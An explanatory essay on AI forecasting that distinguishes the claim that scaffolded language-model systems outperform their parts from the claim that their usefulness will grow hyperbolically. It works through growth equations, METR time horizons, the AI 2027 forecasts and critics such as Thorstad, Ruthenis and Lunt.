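# Arguments that language-model systems can exceed their components without hyperbolic growth in usefulness

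## The two claims and the growth curves behind them

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. On its own it can write code, but it cannot run the code, see the result or keep notes from one session to the next. Developers therefore combine the model with other software. For programming work, they often add a code runner that executes what the model writes, a memory file that records progress, and a suite of tests that shows which features work. Together, these parts finish jobs at which the model alone fails. Some forecasters therefore expect the practical usefulness of AI to grow at an ever-rising rate, along a hyperbolic curve. Their critics agree that the parts achieve more together than the model does alone, but deny that hyperbolic growth follows from this.

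A speaker at AI Engineer Europe (2026), a developers' conference, described one such system, which the AI company Anthropic had built around its Claude models by November 2025. A user asks for something large, such as a copy of the chat program Slack. A first agent (a model that can use tools as well as write replies) turns the request into files: a list of features, a progress log, a code repository, a start-up script, and flags that show which features pass their tests. A coding agent then builds one feature at a time. When one session ends, the agent in the next session reads the files and continues the work.

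In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic published a comparison that shows how much the software around a model can matter. The engineer gave a lone agent and a larger system the same one-sentence request for a program in which people can make retro video games. Both ran Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best coding model when the work began. The lone agent's program looked right, but its game ignored the player's input because the code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. In the larger system, one agent expanded the request into a plan with 16 features, another wrote the code, and a third clicked through the running program as a user would and reported faults. That game was playable, though the engineer got stuck behind a wall too high to jump, and the run cost over 20 times as much. The comparison covered one request with one judge, and the lone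 agent was itself a small system. But since both used the same model, the difference most likely came from the software around it.

### A level and a rate

The example supports the claim that a system can exceed its components, meaning that the parts together can do things that none of them can do alone. A separate claim is that the system's usefulness will grow hyperbolically, meaning that its percentage growth rate will keep rising, fast enough for usefulness to approach infinity at a finite date.

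The claim about components concerns how much a system can do at a given time, while the claim about hyperbolic growth concerns how a growth rate changes. A researcher can test the first in a single afternoon by running the system with and without a part. *DeepCode* (2025) reports such trials on PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce research papers. On a few papers, adding a component that retrieves relevant code raised a fixed model's scores by up to 70 per cent, from starting scores between 0.35 and 0.38. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show a growth rate. Testing for hyperbolic growth requires measurements on at least three dates, because two give only one growth rate and a third is needed to see whether that rate has changed.

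The two ideas nonetheless appear together in the literature. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a 2023 essay by Seth Herd, compares a model equipped with tools, memory and self-monitoring to the human mind, whose intelligence Herd takes to be greater than the sum of its abilities. Herd adds that improvements to each part improve the others, so progress compounds. Compounding does not imply hyperbolic growth, though, since savings at a fixed interest rate compound but grow only exponentially.

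### The terms

A component is one part of an AI system: a model, a single call to a model, a tool, a memory store or a checking step. A system is a set of components that work together on a task. *Agentic Software* (2026) formally defines a system as a language model, a set of tools, a memory, and a planning mechanism that breaks the user's request into actions. In a repeating loop, the model reads the memory and the current state of the task and chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the outcome becomes the new state. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) instead lists five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection). Three of these are only extra instructions in the text the model receives, so a component need not be a separate program.

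The scaffold, which many developers now call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble before the model starts, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that then runs it. The distinction rarely holds in practice, because the running software keeps rebuilding what the developers assembled.

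Capability is what a system can do when somebody tests it. Usefulness is the practical value people get from it, such as work completed, time saved or output added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between them the "evaluation gap". According to the report, results on tests before release do not reliably predict real-world utility, because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks. In the case of the game maker, a playable game is evidence of capability, but how useful the system was depends on whether anybody wanted the game at twenty times the price.

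### The growth curves

Let A be the quantity that grows. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists and AI forecasters commonly use for growth that feeds on itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. On the right, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and r determines how strongly A's current size affects how fast it grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), and the shape of the curve depends on how that rate changes as A grows.

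When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A grows. In the simplest case, r = 0, growth is linear, so A gains the same amount every year and that amount is a shrinking share of the total. Values of r between 0 and 1 make A grow faster than linearly but slower than any exponential. With r = ½, A grows roughly as the square of time.

When r equals 1, the percentage rate is k, whatever the size of A. This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

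When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A without limit. Such growth is superexponential, meaning that it eventually exceeds every exponential. Under this equation it is also hyperbolic, meaning that A goes to infinity at a finite date. Other equations allow growth that is superexponential but not hyperbolic.

Suppose r = 2, k = 0.25 and A starts at 1, so dA/dt = 0.25A². The solution is A = 4/(4 − t), with t in years. The table compares this curve with a straight line and an exponential that have the same starting value and initial rate of growth.

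| Years | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.7 | no value |

On the hyperbolic curve, A doubles in two years, again in one, and again in six months, so it reaches 8 after three and a half years. The exponential takes more than eight years to get there. Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to four years. Infinitely many doublings would have to fit in before year four, when the formula divides by zero. The same numbers appear in a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. In it, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next.

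The curves are hard to tell apart early on. After a year the hyperbola is about 4 per cent above the exponential, a gap well within the error of most measurements of AI.

### Testing for a hyperbola

Doubling times can help distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. They stay constant under exponential growth and shrink under hyperbolic growth, at a rate that depends on r. When r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, but when r = 1.1, it takes only 7 per cent less time. If k is again 0.25, the first doubling at r = 1.1 takes 2.7 years, against 2.8 for the exponential, and the curve becomes vertical after 40 years. An observer would need to measure several doublings precisely to see the difference. Steady doubling times are evidence against hyperbolic growth over the period measured. Shrinking doubling times are evidence of growth faster than exponential, but they do not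 alone establish that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The result of the test also depends on the units. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly over time. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. To support a forecast about usefulness, then, someone has to measure something people value, such as hours saved or output added, and find that its doubling time is shrinking. Finding a shrinking doubling time for a test score would not be enough.

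In ordinary speech, "hyperbolic" often just means "very fast", and writers are as loose with "singularity", the mathematical name for the point where a hyperbolic curve has no value. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) describes the singularity as a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology. It describes the AI that crosses this threshold as moving along an exponential curve, although exponential curves have no singularity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes this change in the word's meaning.

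Their figures show why the speed of growth and the shape of its curve need separate names. They estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Each year chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending rises by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to a little over 11, and they round down. If that tenfold rate holds, growth is exponential, with effective compute doubling about every three and a half months. In three and a half years it grows by a factor of more than 3,000, while the hyperbola in the table grows by a factor of 8.

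The hyperbolic forecast does not require growth to become literally infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects it to. Those who use these models expect actual growth to diverge from the curve before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect this too, because friction in finite systems usually bends such growth into an S-shape long before then. A proponent has to show only that a hyperbola fits better than an equally simple alternative, such as an exponential, for some substantial period. This much more modest claim is the one worth debating.

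### From components to usefulness

The argument from combined components to hyperbolic usefulness has four steps: composition, capability growth, feedback and usefulness. Different writers defend different steps, but no single text defends all four, and people disagree about each one.

Composition has to raise what a system can do, and keep raising it. The engineer at Anthropic is hopeful that it will, having concluded that the range of worthwhile scaffolds shifts but does not shrink as models improve. But *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that with the model and tasks held fixed, success seems to rise by less and less as the scaffold becomes more complex. This is an intuition that has not yet been properly tested.

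Capability then has to keep growing over time, and we can't infer how fast from the growth in compute alone. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Sceptics point out that every exponential eventually flattens. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts this but argues that the flattening need not start now. Both sides of this dispute rely on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task a model can complete.

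Hyperbolic growth would have to come from feedback. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that help in turn, could in principle make growth faster than exponential. Ord thinks that an agent that redesigned only its own scaffold would soon run out of gains, because the model inside would stay the same. Opinions differ widely on how strong the wider feedback loop is. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Two months later Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saw a substantial chance that developers will build a superintelligence in 2027, one able to automate AI research fully or even do all digital tasks.

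Even if capability grew hyperbolically, usefulness might not, because people would still have to turn capability into finished work at a matching pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", one whose effects may be profound but will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Naam sees a gap between capability and finished work already inside the AI companies. On OpenAI's research tasks in July 2026, models succeeded without help 80 per cent of the time only when the work would have taken a person about 15 minutes, while extrapolations from benchmarks implied at least four hours. The benchmarks use different tasks, as Naam concedes, and this may explain part of the gap.

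## The case that combined components will make usefulness accelerate

In a 2023 essay, Seth Herd explained why progress might compound when components work together. Herd, who had studied how the brain directs its own thinking for about twenty years, was responding to early agents such as AutoGPT, a program that called a language model repeatedly, each time giving it the goal and the results of its earlier steps. He saw in such programs rough versions of two abilities that a model lacks on its own. One is episodic memory, a searchable record of what happened before. The other is executive function, which covers choosing subgoals, judging whether a step worked, and stopping to think when it didn't.

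Each ability makes the others more valuable. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. Executive function lets it identify the step that went wrong and search its memory for something relevant, perhaps an earlier order from a similar website. Memory retrieves only the relevant material, so the model has less text to read. Both abilities improve tool use, because the agent can notice that a tool has failed, recall what worked on a similar problem, and try that. Herd also expected many people to work on these improvements. Writing software around a model takes little computing power, so individuals and small businesses could contribute alongside large companies.

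Herd's evidence for these interactions is an analogy with the brain and some demonstrations from early agents, and he concedes that AutoGPT had accomplished little of real use. He gives no growth rate, and the interactions alone would not make growth accelerate. If a system's ability were the product of three parts, and each part improved by 20 per cent a year, the whole would improve by a steady 73 per cent a year. That rate would rise only if better systems made their own parts improve faster.

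In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd focuses on memory, meaning on-the-job learning that persists between sessions. People who can't learn new things rarely get hired for knowledge work, so Herd expects agents that can learn to have a large economic advantage. This argument bears more directly on usefulness, but an advantage over other agents is still a difference in level rather than in growth rate.

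### Longer tasks with fewer new skills

One reason to expect acceleration comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled the reasoning behind that date in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026). He said that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, felt models were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to carry a task through many steps. If so, developers mainly had to add that one ability.

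In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that matches the company's best engineer at the coding involved in AI research, works thirty times faster, and is cheap enough to run thirty copies for every human engineer. They started from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. In early 2025 a leading model could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability, and they estimated that this length doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to exponential growth, 45 per cent to superexponential growth and 10 per cent to slower growth. Jurkovic, who worked at METR, gave 50 per cent to exponential growth, 40 per cent to superexponential growth and 10 per cent to slower growth.

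In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, which makes the curve hyperbolic. The doubling times of 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on add up to 45 months, so the time horizon reaches infinity in under four years. In the equation from the previous section, r would be about 1.15.

The shape of the curve also determines how much the finishing line matters. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half of working time on METR's kind of task, while Lifland's was ten years. Starting from 15 minutes, these are about 10 and 16 doublings away. At a constant pace they would take 45 and 73 months, but on the accelerating curve only 29 and 37. Lifland's much stricter requirement therefore adds more than two years to an exponential forecast and about eight months to a hyperbolic one. (These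 sums leave out the forecast's other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the system cheap.)

Lifland and Jurkovic gave the faster curve so much weight because METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only three and a half months from 2024 onwards. They acknowledged that the recent figure came from few models.

Their other reason is that successive doublings of task length should require fewer new skills. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who took twenty years to build Facebook from a dormitory project into a global company. The work divided into stages such as programming, raising money and hiring, and he connected them using general abilities such as planning, memory and learning new skills, so he did not need a special skill for twenty-year projects. An AI system that acquired these general abilities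 could take on projects of any length. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks should therefore require more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both steps multiply the length by a similar factor. If developers add skills at a steady pace, the later doublings of task length come faster.

The group has also argued that acceleration follows from the definition of a time horizon. If an AI system will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, then, as AI Futures Project put it, the trend must "shoot to infinity in finite time". But an infinite time horizon means only that no task is too long for the system, and its underlying abilities could have improved steadily until then. The argument from skills is more informative because it explains why the doublings would speed up before that point. It depends, however, on AI systems acquiring general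 skills and relying on them as people do. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure of this, since models had so far solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning.

A simpler version of the intuition is that a system able to do a week's work could do a year's work by chaining weeks together. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* finds this partly persuasive but points out that it tacitly assumes the system can succeed at real week-long jobs, which are very different from the tasks in METR's test suite.

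### Recovering from mistakes

By March 2026 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, believed that one kind of work had already entered the accelerating phase. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes trials with software projects whose results are easy to check. The researcher built a scaffold around recent models and gave the system two projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. On each, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with little help. The researcher estimated that, on such tasks that needed few new ideas, the best systems had a 50 per cent time horizon of between a month and several years, roughly 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

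Combining the parts lets the system correct its own mistakes. The model writes tests, runs its program against them, and revises the program when it fails. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Once a system detects and fixes its mistakes reliably enough, there need not be a task length it can't handle, and each further doubling of task length becomes easier than the last.

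Of all the arguments for acceleration, this one depends most directly on combining components. Tests expose errors that the model can't detect alone, and the model then fixes them. The trials support the claim about ability well, but the claim about the growth rate is weaker because the researcher inferred it from this mechanism and from a run of models that beat expectations. The growth claim also applies to a narrow class of work. On an AI research task that depended on finding good ideas, the system made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. The researcher thought that models' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents. Even on the easily checked tasks, the time horizon for 90 per cent reliability was probably much shorter.

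### AI systems that speed up AI research

Superhuman coders matter in *AI 2027* because they speed up the research that produces their successors. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided this loop into stages. For each stage, they estimated how long a human team would need without AI help and how much AI would speed the team up. They held the computing power available for training constant throughout.

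The first stage runs from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an unaided team would probably need about four years for this stage. A superhuman coder would speed up the work fivefold, cutting four years to 0.8. But the systems improve during the stage, and the speed-up reaches 25-fold by the end. If it rises smoothly, the stage takes about 0.4 years. The published median is 0.3 years, partly because the forecast includes a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.

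Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that making coding about 100 times faster would make research only about five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. The gains come from using scarce computing power better. With code always ready, a company could concentrate its computers on its most valuable project, which they thought might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It could also run smaller experiments, waste fewer of them on bugs, and test more things in each. Multiplying these gains, with a small reduction because copies of one system would share the same blind spots, gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5 and called "just a guess". They also expected companies to put more effort into research that needs little computing power, such as building very complicated scaffolds. Faster research would then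 help build the kind of system that Herd described.

The table gives their central estimates for all three stages. Its last column shows how long each would take if the speed-up never rose above five.

| Stage | Human team alone (years) | Speed-up at the start | Median forecast (years) | With a constant fivefold speed-up (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
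| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Superintelligent researcher to general superintelligence | 95 | 250 | 0.16 | 19 |

Each stage is about five times as hard for humans as the one before, but in the forecast it takes no longer because AI's speed-up of research grows at least as quickly as the difficulty. If the speed-up stayed constant at five times, progress would slow down sharply. The acceleration therefore depends on the estimates of how the speed-up grows.

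Those estimates have little evidence behind them. For the 25-fold figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied separate gains together, as they had for the superhuman coder, and got 417, which they rejected as too high. Two other methods, based on small and informal surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their dates have since moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project reports that by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding, under a slightly different definition, was mid-2028.

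### Extrapolation and the burden of proof

This acceleration would not happen if progress stalled before AI could contribute much to research. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the *AI 2027* scenario to make it more engaging, thinks a long stall is unlikely. Some critics argue that language models can never match humans and that AI needs a new paradigm. Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that one might not take long to arrive.

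The reply uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that poorly understood processes continue, on average, for about as long as they already have. In the version Alexander uses, if something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so the chance of an equally important invention within the next three years was 1 − 9/12, or 25 per cent. Alexander adds that language models still improve as developers scale them up, and that if this stopped, companies would try the alternatives already available and continue from there. Alexander concludes that extrapolating from current scaling is the best way to forecast AI.

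In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander puts the median date for AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 2034. Self-improvement enters this forecast only as a reason for an earlier date. It could "go vertical" and bring the date forward, or it could fizzle out for lack of computing power and leave the trend unchanged. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in the forecast. He also lists other reasons the date could be later, including a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

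Lindy's Law is a reason to expect a trend to continue, but not to steepen. The same is true of the rule Alexander draws from it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level has to offer an explicit model of its progress or explain why Lindy's Law is the wrong default.

A reader made a more demanding version of this argument in reply to Taylor Lunt, a programmer who thought *AI 2027* far too aggressive. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt argued that language models are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but bad at making new connections. He blamed their architecture, which passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word and can't loop back. The reader replied that critics had made such claims throughout the years of scaling and had repeatedly been wrong. On this view, a critic has to show that the remaining tasks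 differ in a new way from those that models have mastered, because the remaining tasks were different before every earlier advance too.

The reader also observed that proofs of a limit tend to show only that a model can't do something by a particular means. Combined components help the case most here. One of Lunt's examples is a calculation that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, and GPT-3 had only 96 layers. A model that can write out its working, or hand the calculation to a code runner, doesn't need to do it all in one pass.

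Lunt answered that forming new insights is a long-standing weakness of models, not just a current one, and that benchmarks miss it because they mostly test recall and routine reasoning. The disagreement is hard to settle by argument, since Lunt offers no way to measure insight other than personal judgement. The record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of a plateau. But it gives no reason to expect hyperbolic growth rather than steady exponential growth, because people who expect the latter aren't predicting a limit. To argue for hyperbolic growth, the reader relied on METR's doubling times, which had apparently fallen from 7 months to 5.7 and then 4.2.

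### The step to usefulness

The arguments so far concern what AI systems can do. Their proponents say less about how the value people get from these systems would grow as quickly as their abilities. The Redwood researcher expected fairly simple scaffold improvements to make AI significantly more useful than what most people were using. But this gain would come from catching up with what existing models could already do, so it may not recur.

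*AI 2027* describes usefulness taking off. In 2028, superintelligent systems build robots that build more robots. Lifland told AXRP that governments in the scenario would allow this because any country that refused to put AI in charge of its industry would lose to one that agreed. The forecasts behind the scenario do not quantify this argument from competition. The takeoff forecast stops at superintelligence, and METR (2026) notes that the AI 2027 group's later model also leaves out effects on the wider economy that would feed back into AI progress.

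Alexander treats the step separately and expects it to be slow at first. *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that the gap will be under ten years, because personal computers took about twenty and AI has so far spread faster. The gap could be much shorter if a capable system set up the software, handled security and trained the staff itself. Regulation could make it longer. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, the capable AI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and economic output then "goes vertical".

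This is the most explicit account of how capability would become accelerating usefulness, and it relies on AI removing the obstacles to its own adoption. Alexander argues that this is possible but doesn't estimate how quickly it would happen. Lifland had already noticed a gap between tests and practice when making the 2025 forecast. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland wrote that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly been surprising, while real-world effects had been smaller than expected.

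## The case that exceeding the parts says little about the growth rate

Even if joining a model to tools, memory and tests makes it far more capable, the effect on the growth rate depends on how the parts combine. Simple arithmetic shows that the most obvious ways of combining them do not produce hyperbolic growth.

### What combining parts does to growth

In the simplest case, a scaffold multiplies the model's output by a fixed amount. Let the model's output be M and the system's output 3M. If M doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4, the system's output goes from 3 to 6 to 12, so both grow at the same percentage rate. Tripling equals about 1.6 doublings, so if M doubled every seven months instead, the system would reach any given level about 11 months before the model alone.

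Growth does speed up while people are adopting the scaffold. If the whole threefold gain arrived in one year, output would grow sixfold that year and then return to doubling each year. Someone who stopped measuring at the end of that first year would see the acceleration but not the slowdown after it. A new threefold gain every year would keep growth at sixfold a year, which is very fast but still exponential. Hyperbolic growth would require the gains to arrive at ever-shorter intervals.

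Components can also reinforce one another, as Herd argued. Multiplying the parts together, as in the three-part system described earlier, raises the growth rate but leaves it steady. If four components each improve by 10 per cent a year, the whole improves by 46 per cent a year. It doubles in under two years, while each component takes more than seven. A fifth component of the same kind would raise the rate to 61 per cent. If developers added another every year forever, output would eventually outgrow any exponential, but it still wouldn't reach infinity at a finite date.

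Addition is the most misleading case, because total output can look hyperbolic for years. This can happen, for example, when a large part of output grows by 5 per cent a year and a small part grows by 50 per cent.

| Years | Slow part | Fast part | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 115 | 76 | 23% |
| 10 | 147 | 577 | 41% |
| 15 | 187 | 4,379 | 48% |
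| 20 | 239 | 33,253 | 49.7% |

The total's growth rate is an average of the two parts' rates, weighted by each part's share of the total. It rises as the faster-growing part makes up more of the total, but it can never exceed 50 per cent. The total first doubles in 5.2 years, then in 2.9, then in 2.2. These shrinking doubling times resemble hyperbolic growth, but they level off at 1.7 years.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make an argument of this form in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They add together human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and the cognitive work of AI systems, which by their estimate grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the growth rate of the total rises steeply, and a century of technological progress could follow in a few years. That would transform the world without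 a hyperbola, since the combined rate would rise to AI's own rate and stop there. (They argue separately that AI might improve its own software in a loop.)

Critics doubt that AI's growth rate will last. The rate combines growth in three things: computing power for training models, computing power for running them, and the efficiency of algorithms. These depend on one another, because companies would probably spend less on computers if algorithms stopped improving. The comparison with human researchers also counts each year's better computers as part of AI's growth but not as part of the researchers' growth, although they use better computers too.

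Reaching a higher level does not speed up growth in any of these models. Hyperbolic growth requires a strong effect of this kind. In an example from Ord, the effect is too weak because the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level. Growth then outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the exponent r sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the current level A, so it determines what happens to a scaffold's threefold gain. Suppose two systems have k = 0.25, and one starts at 1 and the other at 3. When r = 1, the better system stays three times ahead. When r = ½, its lead shrinks to about 1.8 times after ten years. When r = 2, it is nine times ahead after one year and grows without bound as it approaches 16 months, while the other system takes four years to reach that point. We can't infer r from the size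 of the gain, so measuring the gain doesn't show whether the lead will shrink, last or grow.

### Doubts about the gains themselves

Some sceptics accept that combining components brings large gains and deny only that these gains imply hyperbolic growth. Others doubt the gains. People often confuse these positions, but evidence against one may not count against the other.

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis discussed reinforcement learning, which developers were then using to train models by rewarding good answers. Ruthenis expected the resulting skills to stay within fields where answers are easy to check. In other fields, developers could have an AI system do the grading or let the model reason for longer, but Ruthenis thought these methods would at best bring a "fixed-size improvement", which would be a one-time gain with no lasting change in the growth rate.

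Ruthenis was harsher about scaffolds, arguing that they had become more and more contrived and achieved almost nothing. On this view, if models had any real capacity for autonomy, even the crudest AutoGPT set-up of early 2023 would have brought it out. This goes too far, because in Anthropic's game-making comparison the same model produced a broken game on its own and a playable one as part of a larger system.

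Ruthenis did accept the scaling laws, which relate a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, to the computing power and data used to train it. But perplexity can keep improving as those laws predict without a matching improvement in usefulness.

Another of these doubts applies directly to the forecast of accelerating time horizons, which assumes that general skills such as planning will work on tasks of any length. In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis reported having expected models to learn a compact method of reasoning that they could continue indefinitely. Instead, they seemed to acquire a fixed "reasoning horizon", which developers had to extend with more training. Ruthenis suspected that each extension would need steeply, perhaps exponentially, more computing power. If the increase is exponential, then exponential growth in computing power would produce only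 linear growth in the length of tasks models can complete.

Ruthenis allowed that these predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics, an exception that AI's mathematical results have since brought into play.

Doubting the gains does not commit anyone to slow growth. Ruthenis expected somebody to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default it would kill everyone within a year. One reader held almost the opposite combination of views. Language models were already good enough, the reader argued, and would reach human level once developers added memory and executive function, but progress beyond that could take years. So Ruthenis distrusted composition and expected an explosion, while the reader trusted composition and expected a gradual climb. (Someone else objected that AI works so much faster than people that those years might shrink to days or weeks.)

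Lunt expected more from scaffolds than Ruthenis did. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would stay on task much longer, use tools better and test its own work. But he thought such gains were hiding a plateau in the model itself. Models had improved mainly at what he called "shallow thinking", meaning recall and step-by-step reasoning, and barely at "deep thinking", the unconscious search for new connections that produces clever jokes and scientific breakthroughs.

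If Lunt is right, growth should slow as developers use up the improvements available outside the model. An *AI 2027* co-author disputed Lunt's explanation, saying that the ability to stay on task for longer looked like an increase in general intelligence and would come mostly from better models rather than better scaffolds. This matters for forecasting because two systems with the same score today may improve at different rates, depending on whether the model or the scaffold produced their earlier gains.

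A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A mechanism called attention lets each layer use what the layer below it computed for every earlier token. Several readers pointed this out in response to Lunt's claim that the model starts again after each token with its working memory wiped.

Lunt replied that a layer passes on only its output, which is narrower than the computation inside it, so the model may have to repeat work. Readers answered that this inner computation is only a step or two deep, so repeating it takes little extra work, and that it mainly adds stored knowledge. Lunt conceded that the problem might be small.

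Another correction was to Lunt's claim that models are too wide and shallow for deep thinking. People react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so a conscious reaction can involve a chain of at most 200 neurons, only about twice the number of layers in GPT-3. Lunt answered, fairly, that nobody does deep thinking in 200 milliseconds.

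A co-author of *AI 2027* compared models that write out their reasoning to a person whose short-term memory vanishes every ten seconds, but who can add text to a file by thinking and always see it. This person would struggle at first, but after years of practice could think fairly well through the notes. The exchange doesn't change Lunt's main observation that models had few original ideas in the work he gave them, but it weakens his reason for expecting the architecture to keep them that way.

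### Accepting the gains and rejecting the inference

Another of Lunt's readers thought such a detailed argument was unnecessary. This reader wrote that the best objection to *AI 2027* is that it assumes, with little evidence, that a superexponential phase will start soon. The data points in favour of such a phase probably reflected something temporary. This objection would hold even if scaffolds tripled what models can do.

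In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long review of the forecast's methods, the blogger titotal makes the same assumption a main target. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to that review, agrees that the curve is unjustified. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when experimenting with the forecast's code. That probability is too low, because weak evidence for a hyperbola doesn't make one nearly impossible. But it is reasonable to ask the people who predict a hyperbola for evidence.

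The philosopher David Thorstad makes that demand at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast its intelligence would grow from there. He first shows how much the hypothesis assumes. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months. By 17.9 months it has multiplied by a thousand, and the curve becomes vertical at 18 months.

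A period of fast growth is not enough to support a claim of sustained hyperbolic growth. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century its growth was exponential or even hyperbolic. A 1960 model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

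Thorstad expects AI progress to slow for similar reasons. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Chip-makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, as its productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same trouble, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

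Physical limits and bottlenecks could also slow the process, and even a small part of the work can be a bottleneck. If a few tasks that connect one stage of research to the next still require a person, a system could be superhuman at everything else but unable to accelerate without limit.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. But this evidence depends on the choice of units, as the earlier example of chess ratings showed.

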